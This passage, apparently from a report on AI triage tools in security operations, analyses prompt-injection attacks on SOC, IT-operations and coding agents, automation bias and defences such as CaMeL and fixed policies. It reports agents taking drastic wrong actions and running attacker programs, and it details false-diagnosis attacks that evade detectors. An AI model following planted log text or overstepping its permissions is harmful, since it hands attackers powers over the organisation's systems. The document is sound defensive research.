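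A related attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, called ShadowLeak, would have been even harder for a company to notice. A hidden instruction in an email told the agent to search the user's Gmail account and send the results to an outside address. The request came from the AI provider's servers, so the company's monitoring of laptops and browsers might not have detected it. Researchers reported the attack in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August. There was no public evidence of victims in this case either, but this is less reassuring when victims' own records may not show the theft.

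### How these settings compare with security work

The settings differ in how common hostile input is, whether the truth comes out and whether the people affected can object:

| Setting | Known hostile input | How an error may come to light | Who could object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security alerts | Real attacks in perhaps 1% of alerts | A later alert, or the stolen data appearing somewhere | The company, if it discovers the attack |
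| Medicine | Simulated attacks only | A later scan, a biopsy or worsening illness | The patient, through a second opinion |
| Job applications | Hidden text in about 1% of résumés | The work of the person hired | A rejected applicant, without the rival's file |
| Research papers | At least 18 papers in July 2025 | Readers who check a published paper | Authors, about reviews of their own paper |
| Office email | Demonstrations, with no known victims | The stolen data appearing somewhere | People whose data leaked, if anyone tells them |

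The two 1% figures measure different things. An alert about a real attack should reach an analyst, so detecting the attack is enough to decide the verdict. An applicant who hides keywords may still be the best candidate. An employer that finds the keywords learns something about the applicant's honesty but little about their skills, so it still has to judge the visible résumé.

Attacks appear to be much rarer in medicine than among security alerts, so the base-rate problem is worse. If one scan in 100,000 contained planted text, a filter that caught every such scan but wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others would raise about 100 false alarms for each real case. A hospital might reasonably focus instead on controlling who can alter a scan before it reaches the model, which would also protect against other kinds of tampering.

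A missed cancer usually becomes apparent eventually, though perhaps too late for the patient, and doctors can then compare the outcome with the model's original answer. Employers can't make this comparison for the people they reject. If a model ranks a good applicant last, that person works elsewhere and the mistake never appears in the employer's data. A security operations centre (SOC) has the same problem with closed alerts. An employer or SOC that checks only what the model passed on will overestimate the model's accuracy, so it also needs to examine a random sample of the rest.

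The right to object is of limited use to someone who doesn't know what happened. A patient can ask another doctor to look at the scan, but a job applicant who lost to a rival with hidden text in their application would see only a rejection. Authors can usually reply to reviews of their own papers, but not to a review that helped a competitor's paper.

Reviewers can also wrongly accuse authors of hiding text in their papers. The organisers of NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, hid their own text in papers in 2026 to catch reviewers who used AI. The computer scientist Sören Auer recounts in The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) that he found the text and rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted it. He withdrew the objection only after he saw similar text in a second paper.

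Such a mistake could lead to serious penalties for authors. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) reports that ICLR, a third conference in the field, now treats hidden instructions to language models as research misconduct, and ICML lists prompt injection among the abuses that can lead to "cascading" rejections. NeurIPS told reviewers who asked about the hidden text not to penalise the papers. A reviewer who noticed it but did not ask could still have blamed the authors, who had no reason to suspect it was there.

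## What follows a wrong verdict: automatic action and human review

Suppose a triage tool treats the note on the night-time database copy, "approved migration", as true. The harm depends on what the company allows the tool to do. If the tool can close alerts, it closes this one, and the theft continues without anyone looking at it. If it only writes summaries, an analyst reads in the morning that a service account copied the customer database as part of an approved migration, and can still open the original event and check whether that is true.

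The tool can also make the opposite mistake and judge a real migration to be a theft. The cost of both mistakes rises with the tool's permissions:

| What the tool may do | A theft judged harmless | A real migration judged a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Write summaries | An analyst may dismiss the alert | An analyst loses some time |
| Close alerts | The theft continues and nobody looks at it | The alert stays open and an analyst loses some time |
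| Edit the list of approved storage | Later copies to the thief's storage may raise no alert | The new supplier's storage may lose its approval |
| Disable accounts and cut off machines | The theft continues | The migration stops halfway, along with every other job that uses the account |
| Run commands on servers | The tool may make a change that the thief suggested | The tool may "repair" a server that was working |

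### A tool with more power than the attacker

The thief in this example controls one service account, which can't edit the list of approved storage or disable anyone's login. If the tool can do these things and the thief's text leads it to, the thief has used powers that the company never gave the stolen account. The tool has become a confused deputy, like an internal assistant that opens payroll files for someone with no right to them.

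Ordinary access controls don't prevent this. When the tool tries to disable an account, the system checks whether the tool has permission, and it does. The check doesn't show that the tool is acting because of a note the thief typed.

A tool's permissions limit the direct harm a wrong verdict can do. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for a university SOC that could only read from other systems. If the agent was misled, the SOC would waste an investigation, but the agent could not change anything in those systems.

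Agents with wider powers can do much more damage. SecurityWeek reports claims by Tenet, a security start-up, that planted text led AI agents to take over an internet domain through Cloudflare and steal cloud credentials through Datadog, a monitoring service. In one version of the attack, a firewall blocked a malicious request but logged it word for word, and an agent then read the attacker's instructions in the log. These are a vendor's claims about its own research, but the instructions took the same route as in the log experiments described earlier.

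The risk also depends on the model. In the LogJack tests, Shah found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command word for word, while the most vulnerable model usually did.

### Harmful repairs in IT operations

The most detailed test of this problem comes from IT operations, where companies use agents to diagnose and repair faults. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, set up a social network, an online shop and a hotel-booking service in a laboratory. An agent managed each one and could read the system's records and run commands.

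The attacker was an outsider with no login and no knowledge of the agent. The attacker sent faulty requests to the public website, causing enough errors to raise an alert and leaving text in the error records. In that text, the attacker gave a plausible but false cause for the errors and suggested a repair. Depending on the trial, the repair would have added a source of malicious software, restored an old version with a known flaw or weakened a security setting.

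The database thief has to explain away an alert he wanted to avoid, whereas the outsider in this attack triggers the alert on purpose and can prepare an explanation that fits it.

The researchers ran 180 trials, five for each combination of three services, two agent designs, two models and three repairs. The agents chose the attacker's repair in an average of 90% of trials, with rates of 96% for GPT-4o and 84% for GPT-4.1. Even the most resistant combination of agent design and model chose it in 82% of its trials.

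Pasquini and colleagues took the set-up that had been easiest to attack and replaced the false diagnosis with ten well-known styles of prompt injection. None of them worked, and the agent recognised the text as an attack in about half of the runs. The false diagnosis got past three injection detectors, including DataSentinel and a newer version of Prompt Guard. It contained a suggested action as well as a false explanation, but it worked by appearing to help the agent with its task.

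The agents sometimes made the false diagnosis more convincing. In one run, the agent looked up the web server's exact version, which the attacker had not supplied, and added it to the explanation. An engineer who checked that detail would have found it correct.

A trial counted as a success if the agent settled on the attacker's repair. Pasquini and colleagues did not test whether an engineer would have approved it. Another language model scored the results, and the researchers found no errors in the 20 they checked by hand. Both tested models are now old, and the attack's lower success rate against GPT-4.1 suggests that newer models may do better.

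The proposed defence, AIOpsShield, removes the outsider's text before the agent reads it. Defenders first send a harmless marker to every public input and note which record fields it appears in. A filter then replaces the contents of those fields with neutral labels. The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still see when a value recurs. When the researchers repeated the attacks with the filter in place, none succeeded. The filter can fail if the defenders miss a field, or if an attacker reaches the agent by another route, such as a malicious tool.

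This defence would be harder to use in a SOC. Pasquini and colleagues argue that users' text rarely helps diagnose a fault, and their tests support this. But in security work, that text may be the main evidence. For example, if a web address contains an SQL injection, replacing the address with a label hides the attack from the model. The researchers expect their attack to work against AI-driven SOCs too, though they did not test any.

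### Blocking the wrong machine

Nguyen tested an automated SOC in which a model read the logs and changed the firewall without a person's approval. In a 2026 preprint, Nguyen calls the attack "actuator hijacking" because the attacker gains influence over the part of the system that acts. The attacker doesn't need access to the SOC and only has to cause activity that it logs, which intruders do anyway.

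Without a defence, the attacks succeeded in three of eight scenarios. In one, the SOC blocked the gateway that connects the company's network to other networks, so the company's own security system would have caused an outage.

Nguyen's defence requires every detail of an action, such as the address to block, to come from a trusted field in the log rather than from the model's reasoning, which the attacker's text may have influenced. With this and the other protections on, no attack succeeded in any of the eight scenarios.

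Nguyen presents this as a case study of one model in one installation. With eight scenarios, the true success rate without a defence could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 76%, and the difference between three successes without a defence and none with one could be chance. The experiment shows that the attack can work on a real system from start to finish, but gives little evidence of how often it would succeed.

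### How false positives become a weapon

A false positive usually takes up only a few minutes of an analyst's time if the tool just gives advice, but if the tool can cut off machines, a false positive can cause the damage an attacker wants. For example, an attacker who can't shut down a company's payroll server may be able to make it look infected, and the tool will then shut it down.

A tool's average false-positive rate understates this risk because an attacker can choose the target, whereas ordinary mistakes affect whichever machines trigger a rule, many of them laptops with one user. Addington, who has designed limits for SOC agents, gives the example of isolating a domain controller, the server that checks logins across a Windows network. Isolating it could leave many employees unable to work.

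Automatic blocking therefore needs much stronger evidence than passing an alert to an analyst. The earlier rule for closing alerts can be adapted by replacing the cost of a needless review with C_block, the cost of wrongly blocking something. If the only alternative is to let a possible attack continue, blocking is the cheaper choice when

p > C_block / (C_block + C_miss).

Suppose the company loses 1 unit from a needless review, 500 from wrongly cutting off the database server and 1,000 from a missed attack. It should send an alert to an analyst when the chance of an attack is above about 0.1%, but cut off the server only when the chance is above 33%. If an analyst could look at the alert before much harm was done, the threshold for cutting off the server automatically should be even higher. A tool that uses the same threshold for both decisions will either miss attacks or cause needless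 outages.

The models in Barnes (2026), in *OpenSec*, took drastic action too readily. Barnes simulated attacks that began with a phishing email and spread while the model investigated. The model could isolate machines, block internet domains and reset accounts. Each of the four models handled 40 incidents:

| Model | Incidents in which it acted | Incidents with at least one wrong action | Wrong actions, as a share of the incidents in which it acted |
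|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 83% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% |

The last column, calculated from the other two, suggests that Claude made fewer mistakes mainly because it acted less often. In the other 37.5% of incidents, Claude took no action to stop a real attack. According to Barnes, all four models correctly identified the real threat when they acted, but they also acted against the wrong targets. They checked trusted evidence about the target before only 38% to 54% of their actions.

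Planted text appeared in every scenario, so the experiment can't show how the models would have behaved without it. But even with the most effective type of planted text, no model used a name or other detail from it in more than 25% of cases, so most of the wrong actions were probably overreactions to the incident itself. An attacker who wants a machine cut off may need little deception, because a real but minor attack near that machine could be enough.

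### Coding agents that ran hostile software

An agent can also cause harm before it reaches a verdict. In a 2026 brief, the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, describes an attack on two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Its researchers added hostile material to a copy of a real open-source library and asked the agents to test the library's security. Text in the library misled both agents into running the attacker's program on the user's computer during the review.

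Both agents ran in a mode where an AI check decides which commands can run without the user's approval. The attack worked with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In some runs, Sonnet 5 detected that the added files did not belong to the original library, and Opus 4.8 detected that the program did not match its supposed source code, but both models still ran the program.

A cruder attack was again less successful. The brief mentions a programmer who added an undisguised instruction to a testing tool, directing AI agents to delete code. Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, but other agents did not.

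The AI Now Institute says it repeated its attack successfully many times, but it doesn't report how many attempts it made or how many failed. The demonstration ended once the hostile program had run, so it did not show the program escaping from a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain such damage. The brief argues, however, that sandboxes have had flaws and can't be the only protection.

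The institute informed both companies, even though their policies for reporting security flaws did not cover the attack. The brief includes no reply from either. Both companies promote their tools for security reviews, where users should expect hostile code. This weakens the argument a vendor could make that the user chose to let an agent run commands while it examined untrusted code.

The AI Now Institute advises organisations not to let an agent that can run code or reach critical systems read untrusted material. It doubts that requiring a person to approve each command would help much, because people who see many approval requests stop examining them carefully.

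### Automation bias

People who work with automated advice tend to rely on it too much and check it too little, a tendency known as automation bias. They may act on wrong advice, or overlook a problem because the system did not report it. The idea is older than language models. The AI Now brief cites a 2011 systematic review of the subject by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, published in a medical informatics journal.

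In the database example, automation bias can lead an analyst to read "approved migration" in the summary and not open the event displayed beside it. If the tool has already closed the alert, no analyst makes a decision about it, so automation bias can't have caused the error. The company accepted the risk of such errors when it allowed the tool to close alerts.

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) provides evidence on both situations from a randomised trial at Microsoft. In the trial, 167 professional analysts each judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Of these analysts, 56 saw the verdicts and explanations of Microsoft's triage agent, while a control group of 52 worked without it. The remaining 59 received the emails in the agent's order of priority but did not know that an agent was involved.

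The agent had judged all the emails in the collection correctly, so Bono created mistakes by reversing some verdicts and attaching plausible explanations. Each analyst received one attack that the agent appeared to have judged harmless and one harmless email that it appeared to have judged malicious. The results were as follows:

| | Saw the agent's verdict | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Attack wrongly labelled harmless: analyst missed it | 46% | 17% |
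| Harmless email correctly labelled: analyst judged it harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Attack correctly labelled: analyst judged it malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless email wrongly labelled malicious: analyst judged it malicious | 54% | 48% |

Only the differences for emails labelled harmless were statistically significant. Analysts who saw a wrong "harmless" verdict were nearly three times as likely to miss the attack as those in the control group. Each analyst had one such email, so about 26 of 56 missed it, compared with about nine of 52 in the control group.

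Some of the analysts' trust in the agent was reasonable. Bono had told them that 95% of its "harmless" verdicts were correct, which was true of the emails they received. They earned four points for recognising an attack and one for recognising a harmless email. Calling an email malicious therefore raised an analyst's expected score only if the chance of an attack was above 20%, so overruling the agent required fairly strong evidence. If a missed attack were 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the same degree of trust would be a serious mistake.

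The trial did not include an attacker trying to influence the agent's explanation. Bono took the false explanations from ordinary harmless emails and made sure nothing in them obviously conflicted with the attack. An explanation based on an attacker's cover story could be more convincing, because the attacker can write the email and the story to match.

### When nobody reads the alert

Bono concludes that analysts should not spend time on emails the agent has judged harmless, since they usually agree with the agent's verdict. Microsoft's product already closes these reports without review. Analysts who read only the emails flagged as malicious found 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as the control group, or 3.1 times under more pessimistic assumptions, mostly because they had fewer emails to read.

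Analysts who saw the wrong verdicts still caught 54% of the attacks that the agent had apparently cleared. If the agent had closed those reports, the analysts would have caught none.

The trial's figures allow a rough estimate of what is lost. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, of which 120 are attacks, about the same share as in Bono's sample. Suppose also that the agent catches 80% of the attacks and that 80% of its "malicious" verdicts are correct, which Bono says is close to Microsoft's internal measurements at the time. The agent then clears 880 emails, 24 of which are attacks. The company could handle those 880 emails in three ways:

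| Treatment of the cleared emails | Attacks caught, out of 24 | Harmless emails flagged | Analysts' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close them unread | 0 | 0 | None |
| Have analysts read them with the agent's verdict | 13 | 120 | 26 hours |
| Have analysts read them without the verdict | 20 | 300 | 35 hours |

(Bono labels the times in the trial as seconds per email, but they fit the totals for a whole queue only if they are minutes, so this table uses minutes.)

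Analysts who read the cleared emails with the verdict shown spend about two hours for each additional attack they catch, plus the time spent on false alarms. A team that can't keep up with its other work may have better uses for those hours. But a company that expects a successful phishing attack to cost much more than a few hours of an analyst's time has good reason to review at least some of these emails.

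Bono also reports that closing the cleared emails caused no statistically significant loss of protection. With an agent that was right 80% of the time, the analysts found 70% of all attacks, compared with 79% in the control group. Adjusting for the analysts' experience narrowed the gap to four points. A trial of this size could easily miss a real four-point loss. Bono did expect the agent to improve after the trial, which would reduce the number of attacks it cleared.

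### What analysts kept from an agent's reports

A field study shows how analysts used such advice in their ordinary work. Two researchers on the university SOC project worked as analysts in the SOC for 14 months and built an agent that investigated alerts and drafted the closing reports. Banstola and colleagues compared its drafts with the reports that six other analysts filed on 108 tickets between April and July 2026. Three of the six handled 100 of the tickets.

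The analysts reused some or all of the draft's text in 91% of the tickets but kept its verdict in only 67%. They also deleted the recommended action in about a third of them. They were clearly willing to overrule the agent, but nearly always in the same direction:

| Agent's verdict | Tickets | Analyst's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | Benign in all 38 |
| Uncertain | 40 | Benign in 26, uncertain in 12, malicious in 2 |
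| Malicious | 30 | Malicious in 22, uncertain in 1, benign in 7 |

Some of these counts were calculated from the study's totals. The analysts often had information the agent lacked. For example, 15 of the 26 uncertain alerts they closed as benign involved a kind of network tunnel that students often set up on their own devices. In another case, the agent reported malware on a computer only because the alert's background notes mentioned it, and the analyst rejected the claim.

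The researchers did not measure accuracy, so all 38 benign verdicts may have been right. But the pattern is similar to the one in Bono's trial, where seeing the agent's verdicts made analysts less careful only about the emails the agent had cleared. An attacker whose cover story produces a "benign" verdict therefore gets the kind of verdict that analysts seem least likely to question.

The analysts ran only three tickets through the agent in the first four weeks, and one analyst insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. They used the agent more after the researchers added screenshots of the pages it had consulted, and they kept at least some of these screenshots in 90% of the later tickets. The agent's model could write only text, so it could not have invented the images.

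A screenshot lets an analyst quickly confirm that an outside service reported an address as harmful, but it doesn't show what the agent failed to look up. A screenshot of the database job would show the thief's note exactly as he typed it.

Other evidence on analysts is limited. Banstola and colleagues summarise a study by Singh and colleagues of 3,090 queries that 45 SOC analysts sent to language models over ten months. The analysts mainly used the models to interpret technical data and improve their writing, and made the decisions themselves. Kramer and colleagues worked with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, and found that summaries written without human help often omitted critical details or contained errors. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that few experiments have tested how a tool's presentation of its confidence affects analysts' decisions.

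### Whether a human in the loop is enough

Vendors and companies often answer these concerns by keeping a "human in the loop", a person who must approve a verdict or an action. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a research survey, concludes that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous decisions in critical security work. That is a good reason to keep people involved, but they may still miss a particular mistake.

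Whether a reviewer catches a wrong verdict depends largely on what they see. An analyst who reads in the summary of the database copy that the migration was approved can't tell that this claim came from the job's own note. If the summary attributes the claim to the note and adds that nobody has looked up the ticket, the analyst has something specific to check. Similarly, an engineer who sees only the repairs proposed in the experiment by Pasquini and colleagues might find them sensible. The original log entry, where repair advice appears in the middle of an error message, would look much more suspicious.

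Reviewers also need enough time. At two minutes each, roughly the pace in Bono's trial, reading 1,000 alerts a day would take about 33 hours, or four analysts' full shifts. A proper investigation would take longer. Most companies can't review everything, so which alerts people read depends on the tool's verdicts.

Waiting for approval during an attack gives the thief more time to take data. If copying the database takes an hour and an analyst responds in ten minutes, the thief gets about a sixth of the data. If copying takes five minutes, the thief gets all of it. A company may reasonably accept some wrongful blocks to prevent this, especially if the tool can pause a transfer without shutting down the server.

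Repeated requests for approval make each one less useful. Someone who has approved 200 harmless commands has little reason to expect the next one to be different. The AI Now Institute adds that companies increasingly give security tools to staff without security training, who may not recognise the signs of an attack even if they read every request.

Finally, the person must be able to check the claim. An analyst who can't open the ticket system has only the evidence the model had, so can't reliably do better. The analyst could still phone the engineer responsible for the database, but may hesitate to wake someone at two in the morning about a migration the summary describes as approved.

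## Designs that limit the damage when the model is deceived

An organisation can try to make its AI model harder to deceive, limit the damage a deceived model can cause, or do both. Suppose again that a thief copies the customer database at night and labels the job "approved migration". A better-trained model might give the label less weight, while a fixed rule that sends every large copy of the database to an analyst would make the model's judgement of the label matter much less. Attempts to make models harder to deceive have a poor record against attackers who adapt.

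### Filters, marking and training

Developers use three main methods to make models harder to deceive. They filter incoming text, usually with a smaller model, to block whatever resembles an attack. They mark untrusted text by putting labels around it, so that the main model can tell it apart from the developer's instructions. They also collect injections that work and train the model to continue with its proper task when it reads them.

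These methods mainly target planted instructions, so they offer little protection against a false explanation such as the thief's note.

Even against planted instructions, the defences are weaker than they look in fixed tests. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, examined 12 defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, used automated methods that try a text, score the result and revise the text. They also held a competition in which more than 500 people attacked by hand. The automated attacks on defences against prompt injection included these:

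| Defence | What it does | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's task after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on known injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, Prompt Guard, Model Armor | Filter the text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters the text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

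Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers between them succeeded in every scenario.

Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary business notes, such as a policy requiring an extra step. A filter strict enough to block them would also block many honest messages.

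These attackers had plenty of computing power for repeated attempts, and in the filter tests they could see the filter's confidence score. A database thief may lack these advantages. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could fail, not how much effort that would take, and they still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. But a thief who got a copy of a commercial triage tool could practise on it and might then need only one attempt against the one in use.

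### Training on a larger collection of attacks

Training an agent on more attacks doesn't always make it stronger. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that training on the larger of two attack collections often produced the weaker agent.

They used two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, to collect working injections against a small open model, Qwen3-4B. PISmith broke 69% of the practice tasks and collected 7,132 injections, compared with 33% and 4,282 for RL-Hammer. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies with three methods that neither had met in training. They then repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a second training method. The table gives the number of tasks, out of 40, in which the agent followed the attacker under the most effective of the three methods:

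| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama, supervised training | 6 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised training | 6 | 5 |

The larger collection did worse in three of the four comparisons, but both Llama gaps are only one or two tasks, and Llama's two collections were almost the same size (1,783 and 1,671 injections). Only the first row shows a large gap, eight tasks in 40, and even that could be chance.

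The experiment also doesn't show that training is worse than no training. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, notes that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. Even the weaker trained copy resisted the strongest attack on 21 of the 40.

The researchers' explanation is still plausible. An attack tool that finds a working trick tends to reuse it in new words, so thousands of examples may teach the model to resist only a few techniques. He and colleagues built an attack tool that earns an extra reward for techniques it hasn't used before, and paired it with a better training method. The resulting agents followed the attacker in at most four of the 40 tasks, even when the attacker could revise each injection about 250 times.

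Training can also make an agent less useful. Llama completed 40% of ordinary tasks before the standard training and between 15% and 30% afterwards. The researchers suggest that agents can learn to stop working whenever text looks suspicious. Their own method avoided most of this loss.

### What governments advise

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, technical director David C argues that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be, because a language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. David C therefore recommends fixed safeguards outside the model. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

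The post also repeats a rule that a model reading someone's text should have no more power than that person. Under this rule, a tool that had read the thief's note could not edit the list of approved storage or close the alert, because the stolen account can't do either. Nearly every alert contains some text from a possible attacker, so a SOC that followed the rule strictly could use a model only to advise. A SOC that wants to close alerts automatically has to make an exception and limit it in other ways.

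Official guidance on agents also emphasises controlling what they can do. On 1 May, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance from six agencies in the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC and partners, 2026) suggests that reducing or eliminating a repetitive task may be safer than giving it to an agent. The NCSC's summary, covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, recommends running tightly bounded pilots and giving agents the minimum access for the shortest time. Organisations should not deploy an agent whose actions they can't understand, monitor or contain.

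The NCSC issued further interim advice in August. Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, lists sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls among the agency's recommendations. According to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, organisations should also be able to halt an agent immediately if someone detects or reports an incident.

### Recording who wrote each field

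For the database copy, a tool that limits the damage would start by recording where each piece of evidence came from. It would label the note "job owner, unchecked" and the row count "database log".

The SOC's engineers first decide who can write each field in each log. The program that assembles the alert then attaches the labels, and every later program has to preserve them. If a model condenses the note and the database record into one sentence, that sentence should take the label of its least trustworthy source. Otherwise the claim of approval could reach a ticket with no sign that the thief wrote it.

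A label that only the model reads is another form of marking, and the model may ignore it. Labels protect much better when a program outside the model enforces a rule about them. For example, the program could let unchecked text from the owner of a suspected account raise an alert's risk score but never lower it.

The main drawback of the rule is the engineering work. A company would have to label the fields in every log source and review the labels whenever a supplier changed a log format. Another drawback is that honest notes can no longer help to close an alert until someone confirms them.

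### Looking up the ticket

The tool can still use the note to find out where to look. A program takes the ticket number from the note and opens that ticket in the company's change system. It checks that the ticket covers this database and this destination, and that someone other than the requester approved it. It then looks up the destination in the register of approved storage. The thief can choose the ticket number but not what these systems return, and a genuine ticket for some other migration would fail the check.

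This works only if the attacker can't write to the systems that supply the answers. Verified access for security professionals applies the same principle by checking a person's identity instead of relying on a typed claim.

The extra work comes from honest staff whose records are incomplete. In the earlier worked example, 10% of genuine copies had no matching ticket, so analysts would have to review them. Some would probably be for urgent repairs, since engineers may fix the fault before writing the ticket.

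The reference systems also need constant maintenance. When Canale removed the inventory that links devices to their owners, a person's laptop and account became two separate entities with half the evidence each. The detection stages then raised 64% more false positives.

### Planning before reading the evidence

The ticket check is fairly safe because someone decided in advance what the program would do with the note. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, applies this idea to agents in general. With the database copy, it could work as follows:

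1. A planning model reads the SOC's task, which is to find out whether the copy has approval, and descriptions of the available tools. It does not see the note. It writes a short program that gets the ticket number, opens the ticket, makes the comparisons and reports the result.
2. An interpreter runs the program. When it needs the ticket number, it gives the note to a second, "quarantined" model, which can extract the number but can't call any tools.
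3. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains.
4. Before each tool call, fixed rules check these records and allow or deny the call. A rule could, for example, forbid sending customer data to an address that came from the note.

If the thief adds an instruction to the note, the quarantined model may return the wrong number, but it can't add a step to the program.

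However, CaMeL doesn't make the model better at judging evidence. If the program asks the quarantined model whether the note gives a good reason for the copy, and closes the alert when the answer is yes, the thief's false explanation would still work. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that outside text can still determine which of the planned paths a program takes. A SOC would have to make closure depend on the ticket rather than on the quarantined model's answer.

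CaMeL performs well on security, but estimates of its effect on usefulness differ widely. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports a rerun of CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the rival system. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as "comparable".

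Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom also worked on CaMeL, tested it with five models on industrial tasks that a main agent delegates to other agents. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points with the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

The tool descriptions may explain part of the disagreement. CaMeL's planning model has to know the format of each tool's output before it sees any, so Peters-Gill and colleagues added the formats to the descriptions. They found that CaMeL needed this to achieve reasonable results.

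The fixed rules also account for much of the protection and much of the drop in completed tasks. In reruns reported by *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model when the rules were off. With the rules on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. Separation also helps little when a user tells an agent to follow whatever instructions a file contains, because the user has then authorized the attacker's text.

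The protection can fail when one agent passes text to another. In a demonstration by Peters-Gill and colleagues, three agents all used CaMeL. The first read a database of job applicants that contained a planted instruction. The second summarised the result and passed it to the third, which was supposed to send the summary to a colleague. The third agent treated the summary as part of its own instructions and also emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

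The researchers then extended CaMeL to keep instructions and outside data separate whenever one agent calls another. They tested five models, with 949 attacks on each. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and none with the extended version. The extension reduced the share of industrial tasks completed by a further 3.2 percentage points on average. The attacks were fixed, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them even without CaMeL, so the results are little evidence of how well the extension would work against adaptive attackers.

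CaMeL also increases running costs because it uses more tokens, the units of text that AI providers charge for. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), a version for agents that operate a computer used about 1.9 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, and about 6.6 times as many with another safeguard added.

CaMeL's greatest drawback in a SOC may be its inflexibility. An investigator often chooses the next search after seeing the result of the last one, but CaMeL's program has to provide for each possibility in advance. CaMeL therefore seems better suited to routine checks, such as looking up a ticket, than to open-ended investigations. None of these experiments tested it on alert triage.

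### Rules about which alerts the model may close

A deterministic policy, a set of fixed rules outside the model, can limit the actions that follow from the model's verdict. For example, a company could let the model close alerts about small copies to registered storage, but send every large copy and every unregistered destination to an analyst. The thief's note could then mislead the model without closing the alert. Analysts would also have to review every large migration, including the genuine ones.

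Canale first added a simple policy to the triage test described earlier. The model could close an alert only if it stated a confidence of at least 0.9 and the earlier detection stages had given the alert a risk score below 0.9. With Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, this reduced lost attacks from 17 to 11 out of 39, but raised false positives from 2.7 to 7.3 a day. It also reduced the adaptive attacker's success rate within eight tries from 56% to 30%.

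These rules helped, but too many decisions still depended on the model. Canale therefore built a complete pipeline with better detection stages and a policy that acts before the model. Rare, severe signals go straight to analysts. Other signals add to the risk score of the person, device or service involved, and part of their weight spreads to anything linked to that person, device or service. Alerts with a risk of 0.9 or more go to analysts without reaching the model. The model judges the rest under the same confidence rule.

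Canale tested the pipeline on three simulated two-day periods:

| | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Total in the simulation | 209 |
| Found by the detection stages | 127 |
| Sent to analysts whatever the model said | 102 |
| Left to the model's verdict | 25 |
| Lost after Gemini 4's verdicts | 0 |

The policy guaranteed that 80% of the detected attacks, or 49% of all attacks, reached analysts. Gemini 4 also reduced false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

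Gemini 4 still mistakenly closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of an attack, but each of those attacks had at least one other alert that stayed open. An adaptive attacker with four tries at each of seven attacks twice got Gemini 4 to close an alert, but another alert for the same attack stayed open each time. Seven attacks are too few to rule out missed attacks in a larger test.

The choice of model made a large difference to the 25 attacks that the policy did not protect:

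| Model at the end of the pipeline | Attacks lost, out of 25 | False positives a day |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 | 0 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 1 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, one round of supervised training | 15 | 2.2 |
| The same model after reinforcement learning | 4 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, two rounds of supervised training | 0 | 10.2 |

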